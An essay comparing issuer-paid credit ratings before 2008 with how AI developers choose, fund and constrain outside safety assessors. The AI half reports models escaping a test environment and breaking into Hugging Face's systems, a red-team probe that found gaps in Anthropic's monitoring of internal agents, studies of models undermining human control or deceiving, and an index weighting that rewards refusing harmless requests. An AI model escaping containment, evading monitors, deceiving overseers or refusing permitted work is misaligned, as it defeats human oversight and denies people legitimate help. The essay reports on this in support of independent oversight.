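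Banks then combined the riskier tranches of many mortgage pools into a new pool and divided that into tranches too, creating a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. Suppose each tranche in a CDO absorbs the losses between 5% and 8% of its original mortgage pool. The CDO loses nothing if every pool loses 4%, but if every pool loses 8%, all of these tranches are wiped out and even the CDO's AAA tranche is worthless. A fairly small error in estimating mortgage losses could therefore wipe out a AAA-rated investment.

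### One deal from the lender to the letter

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which Congress created, traced a deal called CMLTI 2006-NC2. In 2006, Citigroup bought $947 million worth of subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) from New Century, a Californian lender. There were 4,499 loans.

A bank in Citigroup's position could ask several agencies how large a AAA tranche they would accept, then hire the ones it preferred. Citigroup hired Moody's and S&P. Moody's analysts ran loan data from Citigroup through a model to estimate losses, then compared the estimate with the protection that the lower tranches gave. A committee voted on the ratings. Moody's did not check a sample of the individual loans.

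The agencies rated $737 million of the securities AAA, or 78% of the deal. Moody's earned about $208,000 and S&P $135,000. An agency generally earned much less if the bank dropped it before the rating came out. Moody's had downgraded several lower tranches by October 2007 and every tranche by the end of 2008.

The deal was fairly typical. The commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, and downgraded 73% to junk. A US Senate subcommittee reported in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that more than 90% of AAA subprime securities from 2006 and 2007 had been downgraded to junk.

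These figures make the investors' losses look larger than they were. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig calculated in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018) that AAA mortgage securities issued up to 2008 had lost an average of 2.3% by 2013, and that the subprime ones did better than average. A 2.3% loss is still poor for a grade that is supposed to mean almost no risk. *Collateral Damage* (2011), by Larry Cordell, Yilin Huang and Meredith Williams, found that CDOs built from such securities did far worse, losing about 65% of their original value.

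### Payment by the issuer

S&P's switch from charging investors to charging issuers allows a fairly clean test of whether issuer payment raises ratings. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) examined 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, using Moody's ratings as a benchmark because Moody's charged issuers throughout this period. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while S&P charged investors, but the difference disappeared after it began charging issuers.

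A general change in the economy should have affected both agencies, so it can't easily explain this result. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, because the issuer was likely to pay higher fees or had weaker credit. If S&P had just been correcting ratings that were too strict before 1974, other bonds' ratings would probably have risen too.

The gap between the two agencies was still far too small to explain mortgage securities falling from AAA to junk. The issuer-pays model had also existed for more than 30 years without a comparable collapse. In a closer test, *Structured Debt Ratings* (2015), Matthias Efing and Harald Hau examined more than 6,500 ratings of securities backed by pools of loans and found that agencies gave better ratings to the issuers that brought them more business.

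### Rating shopping

Ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp modelled agencies whose estimates were right on average but contained random errors. In their model, an issuer sees several estimates and publishes only the highest, and investors don't take this into account.

An AI developer benefits from the same bias when it tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score. In bond ratings, the bias is larger for complex securities because agencies disagree more about them. If each agency's error has a standard deviation of 0.2 notches, as it might for a simple bond, the better of two ratings will be about 0.1 notches too high on average. If the standard deviation is two notches, as it might be for a CDO, it will be about 1.1 notches too high. An issuer therefore has more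 reason to shop for ratings when its security is complex, and may even gain by making the security more complex.

The model assumes that investors don't adjust for issuers choosing which ratings to publish. An investor who knew that an issuer had asked three agencies and published only one rating could lower their own estimate, but issuers didn't have to disclose which agencies they had asked.

The evidence on how much shopping mattered is mixed. Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz (2010) found in *The Credit Rating Crisis* that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, as we would expect if issuers had hidden other agencies' worse opinions. But John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Yongjun Tang (2013) found in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* that AAA tranches of CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. Issuers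 had not hidden either agency's opinion of the tranches rated by both, so both agencies must have been too generous.

### Relaxing standards to keep clients

*The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, explains why an agency might knowingly inflate a rating. In their model, an agency earns its fee only if the issuer accepts the rating. The agency loses future business if it gives a good rating to a bad security that then fails. Some investors allow for the agency's incentives, while others take ratings at face value.

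In a simplified account, an agency inflates a rating when the fee exceeds the expected cost of damage to its reputation. Suppose the fee is $200,000, and a visible failure would cost the agency $3 million in future profits. If the chance of failure is 5%, the expected cost is $150,000, so the agency profits by inflating the rating. At 10%, the expected cost rises to $300,000, which is more than the fee, so the agency does better by rating honestly. In a boom, few securities fail and there are many fees to earn, so the temptation to inflate grows. Investors who trust the ratings add to this temptation because they pay more for a highly rated security, which lets the issuer pay the agency more.

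Competition between rating agencies doesn't necessarily help. An agency with a rival has less future profit to protect than a monopolist does, and it may lose the issuer's business to that rival. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro found that a market with two agencies could be less efficient than one with a monopoly.

Fitch's growth provides some evidence on how competition affected ratings. Fitch was much smaller than Moody's and S&P in the mid-1990s, but by 2007 it had a large share of corporate ratings, and that share varied widely between industries. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries and years in which Fitch's share was larger or smaller. Where Fitch had grown more, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. An increase of one standard deviation in Fitch's share raised ratings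 by 0.1 to 0.5 notches.

Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang, 2015) accounted for differences between industries and found no sign that Fitch's market share had inflated ratings. The estimated effect on corporate ratings was also small, so we should be cautious about blaming competition for inflating them.

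The evidence from CDOs is stronger. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared the AAA tranches of 916 CDOs from 1997 to 2007 with the maximum size permitted under a leading agency's own model. The agency usually approved a larger tranche, by an average of about 12 percentage points of the deal. Known features of the deals that might have justified overruling the model explained little of the difference. The adjustments were largest for CDOs with the smallest AAA tranches under the model, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. If the analysts had been adding useful information, those CDOs should have held up at least as well as the others.

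Internal messages published by the Senate subcommittee show why a rating agency might relax its standards to win business. An S&P employee wrote in 2004, "We just lost a huge Mizuho RMBS deal to Moody's" (RMBS are securities backed by home loans), and explained that S&P had demanded much more protection against losses. In 2006, a UBS banker warned S&P that a stricter model might force the bank to use only Moody's and Fitch. An S&P analyst joked in 2007 that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Investigators chose these messages from a huge number of documents, so we can't tell from them how often analysts gave in. The Mizuho message is much better evidence than the joke because it names the client, the rival and the standard that lost S&P the deal.

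### Known models and advice

Issuers could sometimes get the ratings they wanted without pressuring an analyst. The agencies made versions of their CDO software available, so bankers could test a deal before submitting it and adjust it until the AAA tranche was as large as the model allowed. If the model ignored some risk, bankers could fill the pool with loans that carried it.

Benmelech and Dlugosz studied CDOs made of corporate loans in *The Alchemy of CDO Credit Ratings* (2009). The average loan had a junk rating of about B+, yet roughly 70% of the securities by value were rated AAA. The deals were so alike that bankers seemed to have designed them around S&P's model. But their AAA tranches came through the crisis well, so designing a security to fit a known model is dangerous mainly when the model is wrong.

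The agencies also advised bankers on the deals they were rating. An analyst could tell a bank that a tranche fell short of AAA and discuss how to fix it. Some advice is unavoidable because issuers need to know what standard they have to meet. But an analyst who has helped design a deal is partly rating their own work. It is hard to measure how much this advice raised ratings, because the banks that got the most advice were often also the biggest clients.

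### Being wrong about house prices

Even honest agencies with no conflicts of interest would have made serious mistakes. The commission found that Moody's had no model designed specifically for subprime mortgages until late 2006, after it had rated almost 19,000 subprime securities. Its earlier model gave little weight to the possibility of a sharp nationwide fall in house prices, and Moody's didn't increase that weight as prices reached record levels.

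Many people with their own money at risk made the same mistake. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012), by Christopher Foote, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, describes a 2005 analysis by the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Lehman reasonably estimated that a subprime pool would lose about 17% if house prices fell by 5% a year for three years, but it gave that scenario only a 5% probability. Citigroup and other banks also kept billions of dollars of top-rated CDO tranches, which they would hardly have done if they had known the ratings were false.

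Model error and conflicts of interest reinforced each other. An agency that doubted the boom would have lost business by demanding more protection than its rivals did, so the agencies had little reason to look for flaws in their assumptions. Analysts also approved larger AAA tranches than their own models allowed, which model error alone can't explain.

### Why reputation worked better for ordinary bonds

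The agencies traditionally argued that nobody would pay for their ratings if investors stopped trusting them. This argument was reasonable for corporate bonds. In *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Ratings Agencies with Market Anticipation*, Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison (2003) examined whether agencies delayed downgrades to please large issuers. They found little sign of this and concluded that reputation mattered more than fees from any one client.

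A company that issues bonds usually publishes accounts, and investors can compare its rating with its share price and the interest rate it pays. Agencies also have decades of data on corporate defaults. Subprime securities, by contrast, had a short history, mostly from years when house prices were rising, and few investors could analyse thousands of loans themselves. As a result, an agency could be wrong about these securities for years before anyone had proof.

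Subprime mortgage deals also came from far fewer clients than corporate bonds did. Thousands of companies issue bonds, so losing one client usually does an agency little harm. But when staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined the agencies in 2008, they found that 12 banks had arranged 80% of the subprime mortgage deals in their sample. A bank that was unhappy with one rating could take away dozens of future deals.

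Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet (2009) used a model in *Rating the Raters* to show that reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. At Moody's, the share of revenue from these "structured" products rose from 33% in 2000 to 44% in 2006. This weakened the agency's incentive to rate honestly, although the model doesn't establish exactly when the share became too high.

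### What reform changed

Congress passed two main laws. The first, in 2006, set up a system for the SEC to register and oversee rating agencies, but it took effect too late to prevent the bad ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added rules on internal controls, conflicts of interest and the disclosure of past ratings, and required the SEC to examine every registered agency each year. It also required federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules.

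SEC rules now bar a rating agency's sales staff from taking part in rating decisions. An agency can't rate a deal if it recommended how to structure the deal. It also can't issue a rating requested by a client that provided 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year, because the SEC thought an agency that dependent on one client would find it too hard to stay impartial.

Another rule is meant to make unsolicited ratings possible. Since 2010, an issuer that hires an agency to rate a structured product has had to post the information it gives the agency on a protected website available to other registered agencies. An agency that uses the information for ten or more deals a year must rate at least 10% of them, so that it can't just collect data on its competitors. The rule has produced few unsolicited ratings, probably because analysing a complex deal is expensive and nobody pays for the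 work.

An attempt to increase the agencies' legal liability failed quickly. Dodd-Frank made it easier for investors to sue an agency over ratings quoted in an issuer's offering documents. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings, but SEC rules required the documents for many asset-backed bonds to include them. Sales of these bonds stalled in July 2010 until the SEC allowed Ford's finance company to leave the ratings out. It later extended this permission to other issuers indefinitely. Governments eventually recovered money through the courts. S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's almost $864 million in 2017 to settle American claims about their ratings before the crisis.

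The SEC can punish an agency for breaking its own procedures, but the law bars it from regulating the content of ratings or the methods behind them. SEC staff stressed in a January 2025 report that registration is not a "seal of approval". Their latest examinations had found that a senior employee involved in sales at a small agency had discussed with an analyst the need to change numerous ratings. The agency denied that this was an attempt to influence the ratings. An analyst at a large agency had voted on the rating of a company whose securities they owned. A medium-sized agency had failed for about five years to apply all the relevant methods to a client. The large and medium-sized agencies said they had discovered these failures themselves and reported them to the SEC, and the large one dismissed the analyst.

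Some of these problems have lasted a long time. The first Dodd-Frank examinations, in 2011, already found "apparent failures in some instances to follow ratings methodologies", as quoted in Cooley's *SEC Staff Issues Report on Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations (NRSROs)*.

Reform did little to reduce the dominance of the big three agencies. They accounted for 98.8% of outstanding ratings in 2007 and still had 94.15% at the end of 2023, though their share is much lower in some markets, such as insurance. Reform also didn't end the issuer-pays model. Two small agencies that had charged subscribers moved towards charging issuers after getting new owners in 2010. They told the SEC that the 10% rule would make it hard to compete with the large agencies, and the SEC gave them temporary exemptions.

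### The public board that never started work

In May 2010, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a more radical change proposed by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker. A board overseen by the SEC, with investors in the majority, would have assigned an agency to provide the first rating of each structured product. The issuer would still have paid, but it couldn't have chosen an agency for its leniency. The board could have assigned agencies by lottery, rotation or formula, and given more work to those whose past ratings had been accurate. Issuers could still have bought extra ratings elsewhere.

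Having a board assign rating agencies to issuers would have removed most of the agencies' reward for pleasing issuers, who would still have paid for the ratings. Critics worried that investors would treat an assigned rating as government-approved, and that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve. The board would also have needed a fair way to measure accuracy, which is difficult when a security might take years to default.

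Negotiators from the two houses of Congress replaced the board with a study. The final law required the SEC to set up an assignment system afterwards unless it found a better alternative. The SEC asked for comments in May 2011 and published its study in December 2012, according to the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*. The study recommended a public discussion, which took place in May 2013, but the SEC never adopted an assignment system, so the proposal remains untested.

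### Private ratings in 2025 and 2026

The same problems have reappeared in private credit, which consists mostly of loans by investment funds and other non-bank lenders. American life insurers hold many of these loans and often use private letter ratings, which an agency gives to its client but does not publish. State regulators continued to base insurers' capital requirements on ratings after Dodd-Frank. An insurer needs about $1.5 million of capital for a $100 million bond rated BBB, less than half what it would need if the bond were rated BB+, according to the Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026).

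The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the state regulators, compared private ratings with its own assessments and found that the private ratings were 2.74 notches higher on average. Of 109 securities that switched from the NAIC's assessment to a private rating in 2023, 80% got a better grade and 4% a worse one. These figures come from Financial Times articles submitted to regulators by Scope Ratings (2026), a European agency that competes with the agencies the articles criticise.

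The comparison probably overstates the inflation. An insurer has the most reason to buy a second opinion when it thinks the first was too harsh, so improvements should outnumber downgrades even if the agencies are fair. KBRA, one of the smaller agencies that dominate private ratings, called the study "statistically unsound", and the NAIC withdrew it in May 2025 for further editing.

Drexler and Polacek (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, avoid this problem in *Market Knows Best* by looking at actual defaults. From 2020 to 2025, privately rated bonds defaulted more often than publicly rated bonds with the same grade. The difference was equivalent to about one notch overall and three among investment-grade bonds. They also found that insurers facing larger increases in capital requirements bought more privately rated bonds. This pattern would have no obvious explanation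 if insurers used private ratings only to protect confidential information.

Researchers at Columbia Business School also concluded that private ratings "systematically understate credit risk". They estimated that life insurers might need up to $4.5 billion more capital each year, Institutional Investor reported. Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), who work for KBRA, replied that the evidence supports a narrower conclusion. KBRA has an interest in that answer, but the size of the problem is uncertain. Another estimate, in the Financial Times, was $30 billion to $35 billion because it was based on the assumption that the NAIC's much lower grades were correct.

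In this market, the investor often pays for the rating. Jiang, Stanford and Xie found that S&P was stricter when investors paid, but those investors wanted to avoid bad bonds. An insurer may also want a high grade, because a higher grade reduces the capital it must hold. Changing who pays therefore won't make ratings more accurate if the new payer also benefits from lenient ratings.

Egan-Jones built its reputation on ratings sold to investors, and says it warned about Enron and Lehman Brothers before the larger agencies did (Egan-Jones, 2026). It now specialises in private ratings, and issued more than 3,600 ratings in 2024 with about 20 analysts. The firm says its analysts have an average of more than 13 days to rate a new deal, and that defaults have been far lower than its ratings implied.

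In late 2025, Egan-Jones asked for an exemption from the 10% rule because an insurance company had ordered an unusually large number of ratings. The SEC (2026) refused in March. It noted that it had found Egan-Jones in wilful violation of the rule in a 2022 settlement, in which the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings. It also argued that private ratings increase the risk of undue influence, because outsiders can't see them and point out problems. In August, the SEC declined to let Egan-Jones rate asset-backed and government securities, though the firm can still rate companies and insurers.

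British regulators have found no way to remove the conflict either. The FCA's *Credit rating agencies multi-firm review* (2026) describes a risk of conflicts as inherent in the agencies' business model. The FCA asks agencies to keep commercial staff away from rating methods and expects them to review old ratings with controls as strong as those for new ones.

American insurance regulators have gone further, and since January 2026 they have been able to challenge a rating they don't consider a reasonable assessment of risk. They can compare it with other agencies' ratings of similar securities, or check whether the bond pays an unusually high interest rate for its grade. If the challenge succeeds, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' own assessment replaces the rating when the insurer calculates how much capital it must hold.

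## Who pays, chooses and constrains the assessors of AI developers?

The nonprofits and universities that rate AI developers mostly choose and run their own projects. Assessors who work inside a developer's offices have less freedom, because the developer picks them, decides what they can see and can remove confidential material from their reports. Some of these assessors refuse payment, but they still need the developer's permission to do the work.

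The last three rows of the table cover embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside an AI company. They include METR, the consulting firm Accenture, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models work against their developers.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the assessor | Who grants access | Who can edit or delay the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
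| FLI's index | FLI | FLI | Nobody, for public evidence; companies can answer a survey | FLI |
| Transparency Index | The research team | The research team | Nobody, for public evidence; companies can write their own reports | The research team, after companies comment on draft scores |
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis | Nobody, for models already on sale or free to download | Artificial Analysis |
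| Arena's leaderboard | Arena, which also sells evaluations to developers | Arena | Developers, for unreleased models | Arena, though a developer can withdraw an unreleased model |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Accenture has weaker publishing rights than METR |
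| Four assessors at OpenAI | METR and Transluce take no payment; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions and delays |

Arena sells evaluations to some of the developers it ranks. It also decides how many versions a developer may test privately and which results to publish, and generous rules on both can help these customers. It can't easily favour them by changing scores, because visitors' votes determine the scores.

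### Working without payment

METR takes no payment for evaluating models or assessing developers' risks. It raises money from donors, and METR (2025) told them that each of its main programmes could use about $5 million in 2026. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, the units of text that developers charge by. METR also uses both for its own research, so it benefits from them beyond the evaluations.

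METR's website lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic or both, and nine of those 12 include OpenAI's models. The three reports produced without company involvement all covered Chinese models from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen family. If OpenAI stopped cooperating, METR could still test its public models through an ordinary account. But it would probably lose early access and the raw reasoning, which METR and Apollo have been able to read since GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

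METR therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with two companies, though nothing in its list of reports shows that this has softened its findings. A developer that disliked a report could also offer METR fewer models or less time without openly cutting it off.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) argues that the developer controls the terms whether it pays an evaluator or just invites one. Payment creates a conflict of interest, and even when the evaluator is unpaid, the developer can restrict what it reports. The paper also cites complaints that developers have withheld details about their models and demanded results on very short deadlines.

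### How assessors got inside the companies

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a model over a remote connection before its release. In a survey answer, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given METR, Apollo and the security firm Pattern Labs early versions of its o3 model. It said it reported their findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to decide which findings qualified.

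This sort of testing can't show how a company supervises the AI agents that its own staff use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts to assess developers from the inside. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

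Although the investigators worked on site at OpenAI, they couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The volume of material also forced them to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" too.

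### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving this kind of access to a METR team. The team has six people, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR publishes its own results. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

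Anthropic argues that it can't make all its safety evidence public because some of it would help criminals or competitors. An assessor can read that evidence and tell the public what follows from it. This is a reasonable argument for embedded assessment, but it only works if readers trust the assessor, since they can't see the evidence.

The agreement with Accenture is more commercial. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the evaluations directly, although the company says pooled or government funding, neither of which exists yet, would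 be better.

Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture takes in roughly $70 billion a year, so it could probably survive losing Anthropic's evaluation money. The wider business relationship is a bigger concern, because Accenture helps companies and governments adopt AI, and a report that Claude was unsafe could lead those clients to question Accenture's reliance on it.

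### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each has its own subject:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice if a model tried.
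- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

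Zvi Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), he welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees about its own terms, which it describes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* as not comparable to "employee-like" access.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI lets OpenAI control who works on the assessment and what they can access. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, but OpenAI can refuse. Transluce can publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so a refusal at least exposes OpenAI to public criticism.

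Apollo is also restricted in what it can publish from conversations with staff. For example, it could publish an engineer's claim that a team had ignored a warning about a model only if OpenAI formally confirmed the claim or Apollo found independent evidence. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited the findings. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company block testimony that Apollo can't back up with documents.

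Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which could easily discourage someone with a complaint about their manager. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

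### Who controls publication?

The right to publish findings was in dispute before most of the new assessments had begun. Citing a Reuters report of 13 October 2026, Kalkar and colleagues warned that tensions over publication already threatened the assessments' independence. In September, OpenAI had set out written principles for assessors that included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

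Delaying publication makes sense when a report describes a way to get past a safeguard, because attackers could use it until the company fixes the flaw. A delay is harder to justify for a finding that a model tends to deceive people. Such a problem could take months to fix, and the company could release the model in the meantime.

METR's work at Anthropic was the first substantial test of a developer's right to redact an assessor's report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

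METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see roughly how much is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning. This is a serious limitation because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic would presumably have preferred full agreement, so the disagreement is fairly good evidence that it didn't use its redaction right to remove an unwelcome conclusion.

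An earlier exercise went more smoothly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their internal models in February and March 2026, and each company approved which of its private information METR could disclose. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The difference in November may come from the subject, since a company's rivals would like to know how it speeds up its research.

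OpenAI's agreements allow similar redactions. Apollo Research says OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of its own work "meta-transparency".

Transluce faces a stricter rule about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will have access to at least one, but it can't publish any results about them. If it found a serious problem in one, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would learn of it, because the committee receives the full findings, but the public wouldn't learn of it from Transluce's report. The committee can also hear disputes about access and redactions.

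Charnock and colleagues recommend stronger terms on several of these points. Assessors would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company would have to explain any request it refused. Assessment would be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The company would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, but the assessor would keep editorial control and mark any redaction that affected its conclusions.

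Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to this. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo runs for four months and its agreement with Transluce for six weeks, although OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow up with a broader assessment in early 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI both let assessors say when redactions matter, which is probably the most useful protection so far because it makes heavy redaction visible.

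### Shaping the test

A developer can also influence how an assessor tests its models. OpenAI gives its evaluators guidance on drawing out a model's full abilities, and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its programming agent. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5, it used harmful requests that OpenAI had supplied.

This advice may make OpenAI's models look more dangerous, because better tools and more computing time tend to make a model look more capable. In one of the institute's cyberattack tests, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. But a developer that supplies the harmful requests could leave out the ones its safeguards handle badly. An assessor can reduce this risk by adding its own requests.

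### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. It measures how often models refuse harmful requests and how often they answer harmless ones on similar subjects. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public tests with one the firm developed, which checks whether common tricks can get around refusals.

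The score is a weighted average in which refusing harmful requests counts for more than answering harmless ones. A simple version is *wR* + (1 − *w*)*A*, where *R* is the share of harmful requests refused, *A* is the share of harmless requests answered, and *w* is the weight on refusals, set above one half. The table uses a weight of two-thirds only as an example.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score |
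|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90% | 80% | 86.7 |
| More cautious | 95% | 70% | 86.7 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 66.7 |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 33.3 |

With these weights, a model that refuses one more in every hundred harmful requests can also refuse two more in every hundred harmless ones without losing points. Artificial Analysis says it gives refusals of harmful requests extra weight because the harms it tests are severe. The weighting still favours developers that make their models somewhat too cautious.

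The firm tests closed models through the developers' own services. It runs open models on its own computers without additional safety filters, because a determined attacker could leave those out. This is a realistic way to test for misuse, but it means only closed models can get credit for their developers' filters. Part of Mistral's complaint about FLI would be fair here too.

Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks behind the index with Nvidia and Microsoft, and 24 other organisations supported the work. The list has five areas, but the index so far covers only parts of two, cybersecurity and harmful content. It leaves out bias, privacy, and problems in how people interact with AI, such as deception and flattery. The firm says it began with harms that almost everyone condemns, and that its partners helped identify the most concerning ones.

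Some of those partners build AI models, including Nvidia, Microsoft and AI21 Labs. Helping to define the risks doesn't let them change a model's score, but it gives them some influence over which failures count. There is no sign that they used it to protect their own models, and starting with weapons and child safety is easy to defend. Artificial Analysis also names its partners. Still, Nvidia and Microsoft had both declined to take part in the 2025 Transparency Index before they helped shape this rating.

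### Ties between raters and developers

SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's safety framework. It also published the evidence behind its scores, so a rival that doubted G42's third place could check the ranking. Rivals can't check FLI's confidential grades this way.

One author of the Transparency Index joined Google after the team had finished scoring, and the researchers disclosed the move. The author was not grading an employer, and Google's 41 points were close to the average, so the score gives little reason for suspicion. But a rule based only on dates can't deal with someone who is tempted to favor a company they are rating because they hope to work there. Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between an assessor and a company it assesses, are meant to reduce that temptation, and OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors include them.

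Owning shares in a developer creates a more direct conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on advanced AI own equity in the leading developers, so banning all of them from audits would leave few qualified people. It recommends that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit and that everyone else involved disclose theirs. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

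According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Rejecting that much money is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire could still have a reason to please OpenAI if it might one day sell itself to OpenAI.

FLI now asks developers about their ties to outside evaluators, and those evaluators can also give their own account. Transluce, for instance, will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that requires disclosure of conflicts such as financial dependence.

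### How similar is this to issuer-paid credit ratings?

Accenture's agreement with Anthropic is the closest match, because Anthropic both chose Accenture and pays for the work. Accenture also has other business with Anthropic, much as credit rating agencies advised the banks whose securities they rated.

METR has a similar but less obvious dependence. The rating agencies relied on a few banks for subprime deals, and METR relies on two developers for all its partnership reports. If one of them ended the relationship, METR would lose much of its material, though no fees. The SEC's rule against rating a client that provides 10% or more of an agency's revenue wouldn't cover this dependence, because METR receives no revenue from developers.

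Embedded assessors don't usually give companies letter grades, though, so a developer can't shop for a AAA rating. It has more to gain by narrowing what the assessor examines or redacting the evidence. OpenAI also named its four assessors and their subjects before it had their results, so people would ask why if Apollo's reports never appeared, whereas a bank could quietly drop an agency that was about to give it a bad rating.

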